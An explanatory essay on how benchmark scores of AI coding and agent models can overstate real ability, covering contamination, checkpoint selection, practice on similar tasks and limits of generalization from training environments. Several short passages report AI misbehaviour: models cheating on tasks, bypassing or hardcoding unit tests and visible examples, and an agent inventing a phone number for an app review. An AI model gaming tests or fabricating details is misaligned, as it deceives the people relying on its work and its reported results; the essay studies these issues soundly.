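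Finally, the laboratory has to decide which version of the model to keep. Erdil says that laboratories have hundreds of unreleased checkpoints (saved versions) for every model they release, and that they score these to see whether changes to the training are helping. Choosing a version by its benchmark score can inflate that score even if no training task resembles the benchmark.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 checkpoints, each with a 60% chance of solving a typical task, and runs each of them once on a 500-task benchmark. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top checkpoint would score about 65.5% without being any better than the others. Erdil says that laboratories usually run each task dozens of times, which removes most of this luck.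 But repetition doesn't help if that checkpoint is better at these 500 tasks and not at others.

### Contamination, practice and selection

People often use "training on the test" for three different things.

| | In the hotel example | Does keeping the test tasks secret prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the month-end bug report or its repair during training | Yes |
| Practice on tasks of the same form | The model trained on 500 other short bug reports with automatic tests | No, because the form of the tasks is public |
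| Selection by score | The laboratory kept the version that scored best | No, as long as the laboratory learns the scores |

Contamination makes a benchmark score inaccurate even for the kind of task the benchmark tests, but practice on similar tasks doesn't. A model that has repaired 500 programs like the benchmark's may really be good at such repairs, and its score will correctly predict how it does on the next one. The score is misleading only when taken as a measure of programming in general. Sutskever's hypothesis is mainly about practice, so evidence of contamination doesn't confirm it, and a secret test set doesn't rule it out.

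### Why any precise benchmark can become a training target

Karpathy (2025) argued in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that developers can train on almost anything that makes a good benchmark, because benchmarks and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both need a way to check answers automatically. Where training on the tasks themselves is impractical, developers can generate similar examples. Karpathy wrote that teams "inevitably" build training environments close to the areas the benchmarks cover, and that the models' abilities then spike in those areas. He called training on the test set "a new art form" and said he had lost trust in benchmarks during 2025.

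Unlike Sutskever's account, Karpathy's doesn't depend on a particular motive, because competition for high scores would push even a careful team the same way. But he named no laboratory and gave no measurements. His argument shows that developers can train for benchmarks and have reason to, but not how much they do it or how much of the skill carries over to other work. He also thought the models were extremely useful and wrote that the industry had realized less than 10% of their potential.

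Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for. They note that Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning. They argue that a held-out test set is only a partial defence, because the training tasks may still closely resemble the hidden ones. They also give the example of a model that gets more multiple-choice medical questions right by guessing whenever it is unsure, which makes it less useful to a doctor who needs to know about that uncertainty.

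They propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a few long, messy tasks in real settings and people study the record of what it did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for the review process. The trial cost about $1,000. Nearly all of that went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished the review, and only $25 went on developing the app.

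This trial is some evidence against the idea that agents can do only what benchmarks reward. Kapoor and colleagues stress that benchmarks can also understate agents' abilities, such as when an agent fails because of a spending limit or a CAPTCHA. But one success with a simple app is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, and there are too few such trials to rank models.

### How much is known about the laboratories

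Sutskever said that every company has a team producing environments, though he qualified this with "from what I hear". Other evidence supports this claim. Barber and Denain point to job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic, and one founder told them that laboratories were doing substantially more of this work in-house. The products that start-ups sold were also used mainly for training. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

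The spending figures are much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's annual spending with outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions. Zhan writes in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that the leading laboratories are budgeting billions. Wing VC and Zhan are investors, and the three figures cover different things: a plan discussed at one company, purchases from some suppliers, and the budgets of several companies. They show that laboratories take environments seriously, but they don't measure how much of the money goes to tasks chosen to raise benchmark scores.

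The evidence about motives is mostly hearsay. Sutskever and Karpathy know the industry well, but neither described a particular case. Most of Barber and Denain's sources are anonymous, and some sell environments and don't know exactly how their customers use them. Erdil and Yang speak on the record, but they are suppliers. It is well established that laboratories train on tasks similar to benchmark tasks and use evaluations to guide training. The claim that they pick training tasks to look good on release day is plausible but much less well documented.

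Some evidence suggests that laboratories train for more than benchmark scores. One founder had seen coding environments move beyond the SWE-bench format towards the tools that engineers use, such as bug trackers and code editors. Erdil says that laboratories avoid reusing a training task too often, because the model generalizes better from varied tasks. A company that cared only about one benchmark would have less reason to do either. This evidence doesn't show whether more varied environments solve the problem.

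### What contamination added to SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because a model may reproduce an answer it is unlikely to have guessed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why the remaining tasks were so hard.

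OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them, most often overly strict tests like those in SWE-Bench Pro. If nobody could solve these defective tasks fairly, which make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

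Defects like these make memory especially valuable, because a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added it around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, although the model may have solved some by sensible guessing.

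OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the human repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the description and the repair, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much remembering them raised its score.

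Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect on the score by disguising the programs. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. In the hotel program, `count_nights` might become `measure_span`. The bug and the tests stayed the same, and the software restored the original names in each repair before grading it.

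| Model | Original programs (% solved) | Disguised programs (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

Gemini's drop can't be compared with the others, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2. The agents also had to search more. In one case, an agent needed 37 actions to repair the original program and 217 to make the same repair in the disguised one.

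New names might simply make the code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the new names don't make the code harder to understand, but the evidence is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

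The disguise removes the advantage of knowing the code, as well as memorized answers. A model that knows Django, a popular web framework, can navigate its code quickly, as an experienced programmer would. That knowledge is useful to anyone who works on Django, but not to a hotel with a private program that no model has seen. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore measure the effect of familiarity in general, including memory of particular repairs. All four models still solved at least a third of the disguised tasks, so familiarity doesn't account for most of their success.

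GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the old tasks and 17.3% of the new ones, a difference of almost 30 points. Disguising the old tasks lowered the score on them by only 11 points. The rest of the difference may be because the new tasks are harder, so a low score on new tasks is not in itself evidence of contamination.

### Giving every model the same practice

Fresh tasks in the same form as old ones don't show whether a model has practiced that form. A model that trained on thousands of repository repairs will have the same advantage on next month's repairs. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had more than tripled in eight months, despite the benchmark's defects. Better general ability, practice on similar tasks and selection by score could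 all have contributed, and the scores alone don't show how much each one did.

One way to separate practice from ability is to give every model the same practice before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models appeared better than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared after all the models received the same extra training on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The newer models had apparently already received more of this kind of training, whether or not anyone intended it.

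This is probably the best support for Sutskever's suspicion, but it concerns language models from 2024 and earlier answering short knowledge and mathematics questions, and it may not hold for the coding agents of 2026. It shows that unequal practice can distort a comparison between models, but not that practice on a benchmark fails to help with real work.

### Agents that fit the tests they can see

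Two benchmarks from late 2026 compare an agent's performance on examples it can see with its performance on hidden ones. In *AgentSWE*, from October, a coding agent must build another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, to a customer's specification. In the tasks that start from scratch, the coding agent gets the written requirements and two example cases, and it can submit trial versions to see how they score. The benchmark then runs the finished agent on six hidden cases, some of which test requirements that are in the specification but not in the examples.

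In 11 runs, the builder's last score on the visible examples was at least 90 out of 100, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the two examples into its program. The builders were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek-V4 models and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the result doesn't cover the strongest models of November.

Fitting the examples too closely is only one cause of such a low score. Of all the traced hidden runs of this kind, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the delivered agent crashed or ran out of time. Even when given two and a half times as long per case, one builder's agents averaged 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. The examples also helped. A PDF translator scored 0 on the hidden cases with no examples and 34.3 with two, but two more didn't raise the score.

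In another group of *AgentSWE* tasks, the builder had to improve an existing agent. The comparison is fairer here because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones. On a test of everyday assistant tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. This raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Part of the overall gap also comes from selection, because the benchmark always kept the version with the best visible score.

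*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the strongest available in November, on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Each model attempted each task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%. The finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases the agents had received than on hidden cases, across the 21 tasks where this comparison was possible.

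The gap between the visible and hidden scores averaged about 11 points when the visible and hidden cases were of the same kind and 24 when they differed by design. In five of the nine tasks with cases of the same kind, it was at most 3.1 points. Much of the gap therefore reflects how little the visible cases revealed about the hidden ones. The visible scores also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the hidden scores (a rank correlation of 0.96), so scores that are much too high can still be a good guide to which model is better.

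When Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict their scores from the records of their runs, the models underestimated the gap, predicting only 5.5 points. Telling two of the models to check each change more carefully against the examples didn't improve their hidden scores. As with the coding agents that wrote their own tests, a check helps little if it covers only what the agent has already thought of.

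Neither benchmark shows how the models were trained. During these tasks, the model fits a program to a few examples but doesn't change, whereas Sutskever hypothesizes that a laboratory fits a model to its benchmarks. A human engineer with only two examples and a long specification might also rely too heavily on the examples.

A shortage of examples can't easily explain why Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so much worse than the other models, however. Its gap was 35 points, about twice the median of the others. It would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if judged on the visible cases. In one task, it had to write a program that reconstructs machine parts from drawings. Its best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds. Argon also tried to cheat most often, in 5.3% of its runs, compared with 1.3% for all models.

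Cole and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned this behaviour from training that rewards passing visible tests. They call the idea speculative and did not test it for any model. It has some support from developers' reports that models learned to bypass unit tests, or write special cases for them, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

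## What the training tasks leave out

Even if a laboratory ignored benchmarks and chose its training tasks only for their usefulness, the tasks would still be a biased sample of real work. Reinforcement learning repeats each task from the same starting point, so the environment maker must be able to reset the workspace. Each attempt must also cost little enough to repeat thousands of times, and a program must be able to grade the result. The hotel's month-end bug meets these conditions, but much of what the hotel would want from a programmer over a year does not.

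| Part of the work | At the hotel | Why it is costly to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that needs judgement | Can the next programmer understand the new billing code? | Skilled people have to read it, and they disagree, as METR's maintainers did about human patches that their own projects had merged. |
| Changing requirements | Halfway through, the manager decides that day guests should pay half price. | Someone has to play the manager, and the tests have to change along with the request. |
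| Other people | The accountant and the receptionist want different things. | Real colleagues can't take part in thousands of attempts, and simulated ones may behave differently. |
| Consequences over weeks | The invoices turn out to be wrong at the end of the tax year. | The score arrives late, after many other things have affected the result. |
| Upkeep of earlier work | In autumn, the agent has to extend the code it wrote in spring. | Every attempt leaves different code, so each one needs its own series of follow-up tasks. |

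It is possible to train on all of this. BOBA-Bench already uses a program to grade chains of 20 requests, but eight attempts at one chain take as much work as 160 single requests. SemiAnalysis reports that makers can combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor in one environment, and message the model halfway through a task to ask for a different feature.

Mechanize's founders describe similar omissions in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They say it is hard to grade how well an agent serves a customer who can't specify what they want, or whether it avoids early decisions that are difficult to reverse. They also found the environments of the time rudimentary. For example, a standard connection to Slack, the workplace chat program, had no search or notifications.

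Public training data is skewed toward tools that only retrieve information. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) sorted the tools in existing datasets by function and found that more than 75% were of this kind, and more than 90% in some datasets. An agent trained on such data gets much more practice looking up a booking than changing one. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that open datasets for agents consist mostly of web searches and mathematics.

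*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents: 50,275 in web search, 24,667 in programming, 5,908 in solving problems by running code, and only 4,417 in everything else. DeepSeek took the requests from the internet or generated them, rather than using its conversations with users. It kept a programming task only if it came with tests that the human-written fix passed, and a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

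The paper describes the general tasks as hard to solve but easy to verify. In one, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets these rules takes a long search. A short program can check whether a plan meets them, but not whether the traveller would enjoy the trip.

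### Two remedies in a worked example

Such a bias can make a model's benchmark score higher than its success rate in a job. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks like those in its training and on 40% of others. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are familiar, it scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%. In a job where only 30% of the tasks are familiar, it succeeds on 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55%. The gap is 30 points, even though no answers leaked and nobody designed the training to raise the benchmark score.

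The two remedies Patel put to Sutskever would change different parts of this calculation. Training in new environments would make more of the job familiar, and in the table below it doubles the familiar share of one job from 30% to 60%. Better carry-over would raise the success rate on all unfamiliar tasks, which the table shows rising from 40% to 60%.

| | Benchmark (%) | Job with new environments (%) | Job without new environments (%) |
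|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85 | 55 | 55 |
| More tasks covered | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| Better carry-over | 87 | 69 | 69 |

The remedies work almost equally well on the job the laboratory had in mind. They differ on the job for which nobody built an environment, so researchers should compare them there. Benchmark scores hardly change in either case. To reach 85% on the job without an environment through coverage alone, the laboratory would have to make 90% of that job's tasks familiar.

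Real tasks vary in how familiar they are to a model, and the less familiar ones may also be harder. But researchers can roughly estimate how much of what a model learns carries over by training it in one environment and testing it in others.

### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), making items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained each in one environment and tested it in all five.

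The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained, but only 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Within an environment, what the models learned did carry over to different tasks. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

The averages combine large gains with large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's success on WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both require good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. Success fell in 5 of the 20 pairings in which the training and test environments differed.

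In one reported case, an agent trained on household tasks had to answer a question by searching. It kept sending nearly the same query, got the same results and failed. An agent whose training carries over poorly to a new task can therefore get stuck in a loop, though one selected case can't show how often this happens.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. In preliminary runs, as training continued, the model's success rate rose in the training environment but fell in unseen ones. An environment's realism was a poor predictor of how well training in it would transfer. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid, prepared the model better for tasks in a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld, like the laboratory, involves handling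 objects in rooms.

Researchers found that training in an environment carried over better to other environments when the agent had more information to sort through and longer plans to make. This correlation came from only four environments, too few to establish the link, so the researchers also added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training. That change alone improved results in unseen environments. A laboratory that picks training tasks because they look like the job may therefore be choosing by the wrong feature.

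Both experiments used small models from 2024 and one training environment at a time. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger and have trained on many more kinds of task, so the gain of about 3 points can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Adding environments

Variety in training tasks can matter more than quantity. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks involving 373 real tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. The model's average score on nine benchmarks unlike the training tasks rose by 22 points, but part of that gain came from imitating a stronger model. Better evidence comes from their comparison of training sets, in which a more varied set gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than a narrower one with four times as much data.

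Contest programming, Sutskever's own example of narrow practice, shows a similar pattern. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B trained on 25,000 real contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The model trained on the more varied synthetic set did better at mathematics, which neither set covered, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The sets differed in more than variety, since one was real and the other synthetic.

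DeepSeek experimented on a far larger model, with 685 billion parameters. The company trained a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, using only the synthetic general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools and environments were not in the training. An earlier release, whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search, showed no such improvement.

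This is good evidence that training on code and search alone can't give a model broad skill with tools, and that synthetic practice can carry over to services the model has never used. But the earlier release may have differed in other ways. The benchmarks also resemble the synthetic tasks in that a program can check the outcome, so the experiment doesn't test whether the skill extends to work that needs judgement.

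Training on more environments usually helps, but the gains shrink. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on up to 1,978 synthetic environments and tested it in four areas. Average success rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and the curve flattened after about 500. Roughly half of the total gain came from web search, where success rose from 7% to 47%. The trained model had also imitated 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, so the environments don't account for the whole gain.

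Training hardly improved performance in some areas, at least for small models. The MCP-Mark benchmark includes tasks in GitHub (where programmers store and discuss code), Notion (shared documents) and Playwright (browser control). Even after training on all two thousand environments, the model succeeded on only about 4% of the tasks in each, and a 14-billion-parameter version did no better. GPT-5.2 solved 40% to 48% of them, so the tasks were feasible.

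A large number of environments doesn't guarantee broad skill. *Agent World Model* (2026) reported strong generalization from 1,000 synthetic environments. When Dong, Lu and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter model, it beat Qwen3-8B without the environment training by 8 points on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service agents. It was no better on MCP-Mark or on BFCL, a test of calling tools correctly. The test came from a competing project, but it suggests the choice of benchmark can decide whether a set of environments looks successful.

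Results from smaller sets of environments are also mixed. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 environments raised Qwen3-8B's score on a version of BFCL only from 35.0% to 37.5%, while going from 200 to 300 raised its τ²-Bench score from 27.6% to 32.1%. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, and suggested that the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. But the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25, so this is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

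Overlap between training tasks is easy to miss because makers often judge variety by a task's wording or subject. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) warns that these measures may not reflect the variety of abilities a model learns. For example, if every task in a hotel, a library and a car hire firm is to find a record, check a date and submit a form, the model practises the same skills in all three.

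Training in more environments can also mean more training overall, which makes it harder to tell whether variety itself helps. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) avoided this problem by giving every agent the same 100 million training steps and varying, for example, the number of room layouts from 1 to 10,000. Variety helped the agents with new tasks but made it harder for them to keep learning when the tasks changed.

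Those were small agents, and Xi and colleagues saw much less forgetting in language models. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on WebShop after training there and 86.3% after further training on TextCraft. Training in five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. A laboratory can add skills without losing many of the old ones, so training on more kinds of tasks is a practical remedy even if little of what a model learns carries over to new ones.

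### Will enough environments produce broad skill?

The disagreement is about whether training on more tasks eventually also improves carry-over to unfamiliar ones. In the worked example, adding new environments left the success rate on unfamiliar tasks at 40%. If a sufficiently varied collection of environments raised that rate, the two remedies would no longer be separate.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect this to happen. They accept that reinforcement learning produces models that do well on their training tasks and generalize poorly, but call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". In a second essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they compare this to the period before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a language model separately to each task. Training GPT-3 on a huge range of text let it take on a new task after a few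 examples.

They estimate how much practice a similar change would need. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. If reinforcement learning used as much computing as the pre-training of a leading model, the tasks would take a person roughly 10,000 years. To get that many tasks, their essay proposes having models rebuild existing software from detailed specifications, since a program can compare the copy with the original. They concede that this is an artificial kind of programming and doubt that it would teach high-level management or open-ended planning.

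Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of text, mainly fiction, and generalized poorly to other kinds. Generalization appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could roughly continue the pattern even though it had never seen that exact problem. Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his view, the aim is to collect enough variety for the model to generalize, rather than to teach it every skill.

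Patel asked why companies then build environments to teach models particular programs such as Slack. That effort looks unnecessary if an agent that learns on the fly is close. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic's approach. Laboratories might want a Slack environment either as one more source of variety or because the model won't learn Slack without it, so building or buying one doesn't show which reason applies.

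Sutskever agrees that more pre-training made models better at nearly everything, but he told Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. His comparison of a model to an overtrained student fits this view. A laboratory collects every contest problem, generates variations, trains on those too, and gets an excellent contest programmer. Adding a Slack environment, and then an Excel one, would repeat the process for each program without fixing the weakness in learning.

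None of the participants is neutral. Mechanize, which lists Patel among its investors, sells environments to laboratories. Anthropic trains models in such environments, and Sutskever's company is pursuing a different approach.

The best test would use jobs that nobody had built an environment for, chosen by people outside the laboratory. Researchers would increase the number of distinct training environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The results would support Amodei and Mechanize if success on those jobs kept rising, including on work unlike anything in training. They would support Sutskever's side if success rose only on jobs similar to the training tasks, or if the model needed a new environment for each job before it could do it well.

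In experiments so far, varied practice has helped models use unfamiliar tools, which rules out the strictest version of the claim that models learn only what they practise. But the gains are uneven and get smaller, and most of the tests are still short tool-use tasks with automatic graders.

The flattening is not decisive either. Agent-World used 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. Even if each one represented an hour of human work, that would be less than one year of continuous practice, and Mechanize has 10,000 years in mind. The models were also small. But such a large target makes the prediction hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any disappointing result to too little data. The improvement in leading models during 2026 fits both views, since it could have come from more coverage, better carry-over or both.

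### Training on what programs cannot grade

Amodei expressed some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He said Anthropic already saw models generalize substantially from verifiable tasks to others, but he gave no figures. If that generalization falls short, labs will need another way to score tasks that are hard to verify.

One option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model checks one at a time. DeepSeek used a model to score some search answers against rubrics covering several aspects of quality, alongside tasks with verifiable answers. In Agent-World, a model judged some of the training tasks this way, and an attempt earned a reward only if it met every criterion. Requiring every criterion compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge correctly recognises a satisfied criterion 95% of the time, and its errors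 are independent, a flawless answer to a task with five criteria earns the reward only 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77).

*QUEST* (2026) used trees of rubrics to generate training tasks for agents that research a question and write a report with citations. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. But the developers also changed how the agent managed its notes and added other stages of training, so the result doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed. The results for DeepSeek and Agent-World have the same limitation.

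The study of step-wise rubric rewards comes closer to a direct measurement. Qwen3-8B looped much less after training with scores for individual steps than after training with an existing rubric-based reward, so the way a rubric assigns credit can evidently make a large difference. But the experiment used mathematics, where a program could have checked the final answers anyway.

Rubrics for long tasks also need to score more than the final result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and found that a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers increasingly score the steps as well. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that the scores used for training and those used for evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to satisfy those assumptions and improve both scores without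 doing better work.

The quality of the judge limits the method too. On the hard cases in the Amazon study, models reviewing code did little better than guessing. Training on such verdicts would reward mistakes nearly as often as good work. Judges should do better on more obvious faults, and a rubric that names a specific requirement gives them more guidance than a general request for a review.

Real users could supply some of what environments lack, since they notice bad judgement and live with the consequences. But Liu and colleagues point out that records from deployed models mostly contain one attempt per request, made by an older version of the model. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task by the current version, and a hotel manager who asks for a repair to the billing program won't try out eight versions of it. By the time a laboratory trains on the manager's complaint, the new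 model might no longer make that mistake, or might make a different one.

Laboratories can also use real requests to decide which environments to build, much as ShellBench did for its benchmark. This would bring the mix of training tasks closer to the work people want done, but someone would still have to write a grader for each task, and it would again be easiest to leave out the requests that are hardest to grade.

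## Whether models generalize worse than people

Amodei and Mechanize's founders expect varied practice to produce broad skill. Sutskever doubts this because he thinks the weakness is in how models learn. In the interview with Patel, he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this super obvious. He gave an analogy and an argument from evolution to support the claim, but no measurements.

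### The two students

Sutskever described two students. The first wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorizing every technique. The second practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel said the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed and said that models are like the first student, "but even more".

The analogy best supports caution about scores. A contest result depends on both talent and practice. If two students do about equally well and one practised a hundred times as long, the other is probably more talented and will probably learn a new job faster. This is true even if practice does no harm. Similarly, a high score from a heavily trained model is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a person who has barely practised.

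The 10,000 hours didn't necessarily make the first student worse at anything else. A person who spends that long on contests has less time for other things, but a laboratory can train a model on contests and many other things.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever said he had known someone like this as an undergraduate and that such people have "it", which names the difference but doesn't explain it. Patel also wondered whether pre-training resembles the 10,000 hours, since the data already contains so much practice. A pre-trained model might seem to generalize well mainly because it has seen nearly everything before. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pre-training data.

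### The argument from evolution

People might learn from little data because evolution has already done part of the work. Sutskever's argument deals with this possibility in four steps:

1. People learn some skills quickly and reliably. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.
2. Where a skill rests on vision or movement, inherited knowledge could explain this, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years.
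3. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.
4. People learn these reliably too, which suggests that they "might have just better machine learning, period".

Sutskever uses himself as an example of the second step. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

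The third step is convincing for specific knowledge such as algebra, which nobody inherits. But new skills can build on old ones. Programming draws on language, keeping track of objects and guessing what other people intend, and evolution may have helped with all three. A small amount of very general inherited knowledge could make people good at many modern skills without giving them a better method of learning.

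The fourth step depends on how reliably people learn mathematics. Many take years of lessons and never become comfortable with it. Sutskever accepts that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, so his claim is only about learning. He says a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's pre-training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that AIs make.

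He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could explain part of people's advantage. He has ideas about the learning principle that models lack, but said that circumstances made them hard to discuss, so others can't evaluate them.

"Generalizes worse" could mean that a model needs more examples than people do to learn something, that it applies less of what it has learned to new tasks, or that it performs less consistently when a task changes slightly. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. It might need a million examples to learn a skill but then apply that skill widely.

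### Learning a game without instructions

Models need more examples during training than people do. Their pre-training data alone is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a model can also learn during a session from the text and images it is given, without changing its weights. One test of this kind of learning has a human baseline.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. They can press a few keys or click on a cell, and they have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The foundation has published 25 of them and keeps the other 110, which it deliberately made unlike the public ones, private.

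The score depends on the number of actions, not on how long the player thinks between them. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first four at human speed and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. Extra credit for speed can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed.

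The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game in 90-minute sessions. At least two participants beat each game, which is all the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat bp35. Some might have succeeded with more time. Still, a score of 100% is well above what an average participant would get. The value of h for each level is also the median among people who completed it, so a model at 100% is about as efficient as the people who succeeded.

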